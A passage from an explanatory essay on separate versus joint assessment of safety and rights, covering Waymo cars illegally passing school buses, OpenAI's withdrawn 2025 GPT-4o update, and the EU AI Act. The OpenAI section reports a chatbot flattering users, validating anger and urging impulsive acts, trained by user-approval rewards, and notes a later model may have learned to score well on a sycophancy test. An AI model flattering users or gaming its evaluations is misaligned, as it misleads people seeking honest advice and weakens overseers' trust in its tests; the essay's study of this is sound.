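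Koopman and Widen also object that net risk leaves out negligence. If a driver injures a child while illegally passing a bus, a court will not excuse her because she has driven carefully for 30 years. She had a duty to stop at that bus, and her good record elsewhere did not protect that child. In the recall report, Waymo conceded that passing a bus might increase the risk of a collision, but added that the car's sensors for detecting people "remained fully functional" during the pass. Working sensors would reduce the danger, but they don't remove the duty to stop, because the law requires drivers to wait even when they are confident that the road is clear.

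Their remaining objection concerns repeated patterns. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus makes one mistake, whereas a software fault can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cars until someone corrects it. Koopman reports that only about 2% of the human drivers whom Austin's bus cameras caught did it again. Regulators already treat patterns differently from averages. NHTSA considered the illegal passes a safety defect even though nobody had been hurt, as it had with Tesla's rolling stops.

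Waymo also learned more about the danger as the incidents continued. In September 2025, it could say that the first incident had surprised it. By late November, it had a letter from the school district listing 19 incidents, and it chose to keep driving at the hours when another was most likely. Net risk is the same whether or not a company knows about a danger, so an assessment based only on net risk leaves out this change.

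### The cost of keeping the cars off the road

Waymo's defenders make a strong counterargument that taking a safer fleet off the road also hurts people. A reader commenting on Koopman's article asked whether cars that are less safe in a few rare situations are worth accepting if the result is many fewer deaths and injuries. The reader added that most human drivers break traffic laws many times a day.

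Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent one crash causing serious injury or death every eight days. If that is right, suspending the whole fleet for ten weeks would lead to about nine more of these crashes, assuming people made the same journeys in human-driven cars. Critics cannot point to any injuries from the school bus incidents.

The Austin district asked for much less than a full suspension, but the reply still has some merit. If the pause at school hours had shifted a million miles of driving from Waymo to human drivers, they would have had two to three more injury crashes than Waymo over that distance, based on the company's own injury rates for Austin. The district had counted 24 passes by mid-January. Even if the pause had prevented all of them, it would have reduced injuries only if at least about one in nine would have hurt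 a child.

Twenty-four passes without a collision are too few to rule out a risk that high. If the risk were one in nine per pass, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no injury in 24 passes. The true risk is almost certainly far lower, though, since human drivers often pass school buses illegally. On net risk alone, Waymo was probably right to refuse the pause, unless the independent finding that it had a higher crash rate in Austin still holds.

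The reply is weaker against measures that would have kept the cars running. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put human safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking services to avoid school buses. As far as Koopman knew, Waymo had tried neither. Either measure would have preserved most of the safety benefit. Safety drivers cost money and detours lengthen trips, but a company that defends its decision by counting injuries has to count them for these options too.

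### A legal check that did not need a crash

The Austin school district found the problem by checking videos against the law. Texas forbids passing a stopped school bus even if no one is hurt, so a single video could show a violation without any estimate of risk. Crash statistics could have shown the problem only after the cars had hit enough children to change the totals.

This is a good reason to keep the legal and technical assessments separate. A single score that weighted each item by expected harm would have hidden the illegal passes, as it did in the example of the 100 buses. Fewer collisions at intersections cannot offset a separate legal result.

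However, the check does not need a separate team. Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that drove on before a bus had retracted its stop arm on 22 September, and its engineers later investigated because such events were becoming more common. They could do this because they counted violations as well as crashes. Waymo's internal checks therefore found the original fault within weeks, and separation between engineers and lawyers does little to explain why the cars kept passing buses after the update.

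The district could document violations and ask Waymo to stop, but it could not force it to. San Francisco's fire department had a similar problem. Koopman proposes something like the points system for human drivers, under which repeated violations would force a company to suspend its cars or keep them out of certain situations. He argues that a person who had passed dozens of stopped school buses would probably have lost their licence.

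That comparison needs adjusting for distance. Waymo equates its 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. By that measure, its fleet now covers over four lifetimes' worth every week, and any driver who drove that much would collect a lot of points. A fairer system would count violations per stopped bus encountered, and regulators would need companies to report both violations and encounters.

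## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattery, 2025

San Francisco's fire chief and Austin's school district warned robotaxi companies from outside, but the warning at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, came from the company's own testers. In April 2025, some of them said that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, felt slightly off. The other tests looked good, so OpenAI released the update. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

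### The release and the rollback

OpenAI started the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. A week later, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked ChatGPT about opening a café that served soggy cereal, it answered that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

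By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

That figure comes from OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term user feedback. OpenAI did not disclose until its second account that any tester had noticed a problem.

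### How user ratings changed the training

Engineers fine-tune a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the engineers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

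According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". To see how that can happen, suppose the model can give the owner of the cereal café a frank answer or a flattering one. In this invented example, the frank answer scores 8 out of ten on the primary signal and 4 in users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 5 and 9.

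| Share of the reward based on user ratings (invented) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The ranking reverses once user ratings make up more than 37.5% of the reward. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the reward to user ratings would therefore look harmless separately but cause flattery together. OpenAI reported a similar pattern, in which changes to user feedback, memory and training data had each looked beneficial on their own. It evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

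Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the cause more simply, writing that users "liked flattery too much". Later research suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a Meta study, examined three public datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The agreement people preferred was often appropriate, because the user was right.

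None of these datasets contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, which may favour agreement more strongly. A slight preference can also grow during training. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small model using an AI judge instructed to favour either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points.

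### What each release check measured

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidate versions |
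| Trials with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's stated principles | Some said it felt slightly off |

The results for safety and for daily use come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the rest from OpenAI.

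OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered people misusing ChatGPT to hurt others, whereas a flattering chatbot harms a user who has asked it an honest question. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those results mostly to track progress rather than to stop a launch.

The user trials measured social acceptance, which is a poor guide to whether flattery harms people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The study's 2025 preprint adds that such answers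 increased people's trust in the model. A trial that asks users which answer they prefer would therefore tend to reward these harmful answers. It would also leave out the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the answers.

Acceptance then fell, and users complained loudly within two days of the launch. The moral objection holds regardless of these complaints, because people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice and its flattery misled them about the quality of their ideas and decisions. OpenAI had already accepted this objection by discouraging sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

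### The decision to launch

The expert testers call their work a "vibe check". They spend time talking to a new model and judge how it behaves, partly by experience and taste. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted OpenAI's description as further evidence that the AI industry "runs on 'vibes'", but in this case the testers' judgment was more accurate than the metrics.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

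Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the update felt off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never used the word "sycophancy" in its test report. The wording matters because a warning that the update felt off is easier to overrule than a warning that it flattered users, which would breach the company's own principles.

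The people who decided on the launch knew about the warning, so separation did not hide it from them, but it did affect how much the warning counted. Under OpenAI's rules, a failed safety evaluation could stop a launch, but the testers' judgement could not. This is the third way a division of work can let a failure through. The lack of a sycophancy test was a more ordinary failing. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI had its own researchers studying related problems, though their work was not yet part of the release process. A competent evaluation team, working from the company's published principles, should have had a test ready.

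Commercial pressure probably also contributed. By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success inside OpenAI, and the update did well on it. The published evidence does not show whether the people who approved the launch were thinking mainly about growth or sincerely believed that users' approval proved the product was better.

### Would a single score have stopped the update?

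OpenAI could have merged its four checks into one score, so that nobody could set the testers' view aside. Whether this would have helped depends on the weight given to each check. In the invented example below, the previous version scores 80 on all four checks.

| Check (invented scores) | Previous version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | 80 | 85 |
| Safety evaluations | 80 | 80 |
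| User trials | 80 | 88 |
| Expert testers | 80 | 60 |

If all four checks count equally, the update averages 78.25, which is lower than the previous version's score. If the testers' score counts for 10% and the other checks for 30% each, the update gets 81.9 and scores higher than the previous version. The testers' score needs a weight of about 18% to stop the launch. The leaders who trusted the user trials over the testers in April would presumably have chosen the weights too, and might well have given the testers less than 18%.

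A merged score would also have made the warning harder to find. Someone comparing 81.9 with 80 would see a small improvement and have no reason to ask what the testers disliked. OpenAI had already had the same problem in training, where it combined several signals into one reward and a gain in user approval offset a loss elsewhere.

A minimum score for each check would have worked better. If every check had to reach 70, the update would have failed however popular it was. But if expert testers have a veto, their vague feelings about tone will sometimes be wrong, and each false alarm will delay useful improvements. OpenAI could have limited these delays by treating the testers' unease as a reason to pause and investigate. For example, its staff might have given both versions 200 bad business plans and counted how many each one praised. Ordinary users noticed the flattery within two days, so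 the investigation need not have taken long.

### Blocking rules and sycophancy tests after 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing [trials with users] look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

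The rollback only partly solved the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. The reports also cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

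OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report on its next main model, includes results from a sycophancy test. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to do well on that kind of scoring in particular. The fall in real conversations is better evidence, although OpenAI measured it itself and called it preliminary.

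Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also said, in an addendum to the GPT-5 report, that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

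Newer independent measurements show uneven progress across the industry. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.2. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by about seven percentage points on average. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that ChatGPT's memory of its users could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

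Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on everyday choices such as what to name a cat. When the user says "I've settled on Luna" and then asks whether it is the better choice, 105 of the 106 agree more often than when asked neutrally. Yet many newer models agree less often when the user instead adds "right?" to the question, which on its own would look like resistance to pressure. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 48 percentage points more often in the first case and 28 points less often in the second. Neither cat name is wrong, so the experiment does not measure harm. But it shows that a company could train a model against one way of asking for approval, test it with the same wording, and wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

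OpenAI now lets more of its tests block a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model must pass these tests before staff can use it. OpenAI introduced them while tightening security around a model with strong hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence about how the company would treat a complaint about flattery.

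A closer parallel came in August 2026, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy, but it covers emotional reliance and mental health using long conversations with simulated users. In the self-harm conversations, which OpenAI made difficult on purpose, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway, reporting that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Those trials were more relevant than the ones in April 2025 because they looked for harmful answers as well as popular ones. But a small trial can easily miss a rare failure, and OpenAI did not publish how many self-harm conversations it had checked.

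## The EU AI Act: safety and fundamental rights in one assessment

The European Union's AI Act will give companies less freedom than OpenAI had to decide which checks can stop an update, at least for uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as hiring. A company that sells hiring software will have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in a single process, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. These rights are set out in the EU's Charter and include privacy and freedom from discrimination.

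The Act therefore joins components that the 2019 ethics guidelines listed separately. An engineer who follows it has to look for discrimination as well as faults that could injure someone. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so we can examine how the Act divides the work but not how well it protects people.

### A product law that covers rights

The Act came into force in August 2024 and works much like EU laws on toys or lifts. Lawmakers set requirements, the manufacturer shows that its product meets them and attaches a CE mark, and national market surveillance authorities can check products on sale. A company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it is the "deployer". If a supermarket chain buys software to sort job applications, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

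A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, access to credit or border control. The Act covers the first group for traditional product safety reasons and most of the second out of concern for rights, but it applies the same requirements to both.

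The Act's definitions also cover both kinds of harm. The Act defines risk much as ISO 26262 does, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment. A provider therefore can't treat illegal discrimination as a lesser problem for another department to report.

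### Who judges the remaining risk

*Article 9*, the European Commission's official text on risk management, contains the central rule. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and estimate them both for that use and for foreseeable misuse. It must also assess any risks discovered after the system is on sale, take measures against the risks it identifies, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Where technically feasible, it must reduce a risk through design and not just warn customers about it. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

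Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment or how to measure acceptability. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later.

Requiring a judgement on each hazard as well as on the total risk improves on a test of net risk. A provider could not excuse a hiring system that disadvantages disabled applicants by pointing out that it treats most people better than human recruiters do. But this works only if the provider lists that disadvantage as a separate hazard.

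The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter, because it required providers to judge "any" residual risk acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe’s proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and supported amendments that would let providers consider reasonableness and costs, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. Lawmakers moved partly in this direction by limiting the final Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit makes the provider's job manageable but leaves out harms that depend mainly on how a particular customer uses the system.

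### A hiring system step by step

Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants, and the software has learned from past decisions to mark people down for gaps in their careers. More women than men have such gaps, often because of parental leave, so the software disadvantages women even though it doesn't take applicants' sex into account.

The provider has to identify this risk, which its engineers can do by comparing results for men and women, just as carmakers have to compare how well their sensors detect children and adults. Comparing people by ethnic origin or disability is harder because EU privacy law gives such data special protection. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets providers use this data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention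 period ends, whichever comes first.

The provider then chooses a remedy. In this invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the engineers test a version that ignores career gaps.

| Invented results | Original software | Ignoring career gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 300 | 290 |
| Women shortlisted | 240 | 270 |
| Shortlisted people who pass the interview | 70% | 68% |

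The difference between men and women falls from 60 places to 20, while the shortlist becomes slightly less useful to employers. The engineers could probably reduce the difference further by removing other information that indirectly reveals sex. The provider decides whether to do so or accept the 20 places, and it also has a commercial interest in the 70%.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which confirms that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring systems do this themselves, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Nearly all the other uses in Annex III follow the same procedure. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition,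 where a provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards.

A notified body could learn a lot about the 20 places. According to Urquhart and colleagues, the 2021 proposal gave these bodies full access to the training and testing data and, with a good reason, to the source code. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring systems, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

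The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers, including some employers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but do not need its approval.

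This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that buys the hiring software must do the assessment, but a supermarket need not. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains, both employers must tell applicants that high-risk AI is used in decisions about them. They must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

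The supermarket's software might rank foreign diplomas too low because its training data contained few of them. The effect could look small across all the provider's customers but be serious at a warehouse where half the applicants trained abroad. The provider may know nothing about that warehouse, and the supermarket is exempt from the assessment in Article 27. Data protection law would probably require the supermarket to assess risks to applicants, which might reveal the problem. But the harm could still be missed, even though the provider's assessment covers both safety and rights, because information about the software and the applicants is split between the provider and the employer.

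Nobody outside the company has to examine the 20 places before the software goes on sale. Outside checks come mainly afterward. A market surveillance authority can demand the provider's documentation. A body that enforces equality law can ask that authority for those documents, and under the 2026 amendments the authority must respond without undue delay. Equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. A rejected applicant can sue the employer for discrimination.

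The Act brings safety and fundamental rights into one assessment but does little to make that assessment independent. A company could have a lawyer, an ethicist and an engineer review the ranking together, or it could leave the whole review to one engineer with little time.

### JTC 21 and the meaning of risk

Lawmakers left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authority then has to prove that the system does not conform. The people who write the standards therefore have much influence over what providers do.

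In 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten topics, including risk management. CEN and CENELEC, two organisations of national standards bodies, gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. European committees normally prefer to adopt existing international standards because this saves work and helps companies that sell worldwide. In this case, the Commission's researchers thought the existing standards protected the wrong people.

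The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals. The standards' approach resembles that of ISO 31000, a general risk-management guide that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the hiring software. Suppose the provider thinks it has a 1% chance of losing a discrimination case that would cost €1 million, and that retraining the software would cost €50,000. The expected loss is €10,000, so a provider that considers only its own finances would not retrain the software. This calculation counts the harm to the rejected women only through the possible lawsuit. The provider could include equal treatment among its objectives, but the method doesn't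 require it to.

The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards to examine the product as well as the organisation behind it, and to contain clear requirements. Documents that only give guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. The Commission likewise decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not fit the Act, and requested a new standard on quality management.

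Difficulty agreeing on the scope of the new standards caused delays, according to the Joint Research Centre. An earlier scope for the risk standard, preserved on the British standards body BSI's page *AI Risk Management*, still covered the impact on "individuals, organisations, market and society". The European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that by early 2026 the drafters had finalised a text with a revised scope.

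CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), released for comment in May, settles the dispute largely in favour of individuals. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. ISO 31000 appears in an annex.

The draft applies the same process to rights as to physical injuries. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk, and takes measures where necessary. An annex on fundamental rights discusses how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interferences with them. The law treats some rights as absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, but allows some interference with others, such as privacy, for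 a good enough reason.

However, that annex is "informative", so providers need not follow it. The draft also requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. UL 4600 leaves the same decision to the company writing a safety case for a driverless car. The hiring software's provider would have to write down its criterion and the evidence for it, so an authority would at least have something to challenge.

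The standards are still incomplete. CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, was ready by the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

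EN 18286 covers quality management, so it can help show that a provider has proper procedures, but not that any remaining discrimination is acceptable. The risk standard, prEN 18228, is at an earlier stage. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page on the draft from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments, so the text may still change.

### Whether product safety methods suit rights

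Critics of the Act object that a method for estimating injuries cannot determine whether someone has violated a right. Under EU discrimination law, for example, a practice that looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The size of the disadvantage helps to show that the practice needs justifying, but whether it is justified depends on the reason for the practice.

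A provider might accept any difference of less than five percentage points between men and women. This rule would allow the hiring software, where the difference is two points, even if an employer could get equally good staff without it. The rule would also reject a fire service's strength test that many more women than men failed, although the test could be lawful if the job required that strength. More data on applicants would not correct either mistake, because the rule leaves out whether the practice is necessary, which a court would consider.

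Another criticism is that the bodies writing the standards seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. Christine Galvagna argued this in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, but she called her research inconclusive because it relied on limited public information and a small number of experts. The European Ombudsman has since examined a case in which the complainant questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on JTC 21.

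In *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, the campaign network EDRi proposed a stricter solution. It asked lawmakers to limit the standards to technical performance, documentation and procedure, and to keep them from interpreting fundamental rights, for example in the Act's requirement to examine data for bias. EDRi argued for separation even though it wants strong protection of rights, because it feared that a committee of technical experts would settle a legal question without anyone noticing. That fear is reasonable, given how ISO 26262's rating scheme makes a value choice look technical. But a standard that avoided fundamental rights would leave the provider to decide about the 20 places without guidance.

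Broader participation, which the Ada Lovelace Institute also recommended, is a more promising answer, and it already happens to some extent. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Commission officials observe JTC 21's meetings, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, which gives public authorities a veto. People who might suffer discrimination still have no vote, because the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies.

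The best defence of the Act is that products will respect rights only if engineers design and test for them. A ban on discrimination does not specify that programmers should compare how often hiring software shortlists men and women. Courts usually get involved only after the software has rejected people, when they can compensate for the harm but not prevent it. The Act can prevent that harm by requiring the comparison before the software is sold.

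People can also go to court if the provider gets it wrong, because a presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements and does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim. This safeguard is weak on its own, since a rejected woman sees only her own rejection and cannot tell that the software shortlisted 240 women and 300 men. But the Act requires the provider to keep records of its tests, and an equality body can now ask for them. The engineering assessment can therefore supply the evidence for a legal one, as long as no judge or official treats the CE mark as proof that the software is lawful.

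### Road vehicles and machinery

Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on approving road vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union said that the older laws would incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

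A company that wants to sell an automated driving system in Europe therefore still goes through vehicle approval, which under the current EU regulation involves comparing the system with human driving. If Article 9 applied directly, the company would have to judge whether each remaining hazard was acceptable. An assessor could then ask whether driving 30 cm closer to cyclists created a hazard that needed its own justification, even if total injuries fell. The Commission has yet to write the rules that will determine whether anyone must ask this during vehicle approval.

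Article 27's rights assessment covers only the uses in Annex III, so it does not fill the gap. A city that ran driverless buses would not have to carry out this assessment for the driving system. However, the amended Act allows member states to permit real-world tests of AI in these exempt products, under frameworks that should protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

In 2026 lawmakers moved machinery into the same exempt group to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add "health and safety requirements" for AI to the machinery law, which must apply by August 2028. These requirements have to reflect the Act's own and give a consistent level of protection, so fundamental rights may still be protected. But the wording mentions only health and safety, and a drafter could easily read it narrowly. For a factory robot that monitors workers, a narrow reading could again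 separate the risk of injury from the risk to privacy.

### Evidence after December 2027

The requirements for hiring and the other Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers employment. The requirements for AI in products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028.

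Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities themselves, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

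The Act shows that lawmakers can write one set of requirements for injuries and discrimination. It is too early to tell whether engineers who follow those requirements will find problems that separate teams would miss, because no provider of hiring software has had to comply yet. The best evidence will be in the providers' risk files. A file might record that engineers found the disadvantage to women, asked a lawyer whether it was necessary, and changed the software as a result. Or it might contain a standard paragraph about equality that had no effect on the design. Most of these files will stay confidential, so the public may have to rely on authorities and court cases to learn which kind is more common.

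## Joining the assessments or keeping them apart

The EU's AI Act will cover safety and fundamental rights in one risk assessment, but it leaves companies to work out how to judge them together. Researchers have proposed fuller methods, mostly for automated vehicles. Several come from engineers, lawyers and philosophers who have worked together at the University of York. The alternative is to keep the assessments separate and change what happens to their results.

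### Three gaps with shared causes

When an automated system injures somebody, engineers, philosophers and lawyers may each find that something they usually rely on is missing. Burton and colleagues describe three such gaps:

- The semantic gap is the difference between what designers want a system to do and what they manage to specify.
- The responsibility gap arises when people helped to cause a harm but lacked the control or knowledge that would make them morally to blame for it.
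- The liability gap arises when victims bear their own losses because nobody has a legal duty to compensate them.

All three have the same root causes. The system works in a world too complex and changeable to describe fully, its behavior is hard to predict, and people hand it more and more decisions.

One of their examples is AI Clinician, software that advises intensive-care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses 48 measurements to sort each patient into one of 750 states, without taking the patient's history into account. The software works only from electronic records, so when it suggests more fluid, a doctor may be able to tell that the patient already has too much.

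The designers wanted to cure patients, but they programmed the software to prefer actions likely to move a patient into a higher-scoring state. If its advice harms somebody, the doctor will have had the final say but may not have known why the software gave that advice. Doctors get little use from the software if they work out every treatment independently, but if they always follow it, they are no longer treating its output as advice.

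The liability gap is widest when software replaces an employee completely. Under English law in 2019, a hospital had to compensate a patient whom its doctor treated negligently, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong. Software cannot commit negligence because it is not a legal person. A patient harmed by software would instead have had to prove that the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault, or that the product was defective. A manufacturer that met official safety standards would usually have good evidence that it had not been negligent. A narrow definition of harm in an engineering standard can therefore weaken a victim's legal claim years later.

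Burton and colleagues conclude that work on any of the gaps should inform the safety case. They suggest that design teams use reflective equilibrium, the method Taebi borrowed from Rawls, to decide how a car should behave in difficult situations. Simulation software would first find situations in which harm is likely whatever the car does. People with technical and moral expertise would then judge what the car should do, for example whether it may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, and check these judgements against what engineers can build. The results would make the specification more complete and give the manufacturer more control over the car's behaviour, and so more responsibility for it.

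This is a good reason for the three professions to exchange findings, but problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A better specification would prevent some injuries but wouldn't help people who are still injured get compensation. For compensation, Burton and colleagues propose a separate legal change called "tech neutrality", so that the law does not reward companies for replacing people with machines. They also acknowledge that their design method doesn't cover responsibility for what happens after the design stage.

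### An assurance argument for ethics

Safety cases have long been used in other industries, including Britain's offshore oil industry, which adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the same kind of structured argument to show that a system is ethically acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated place, meaning that the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

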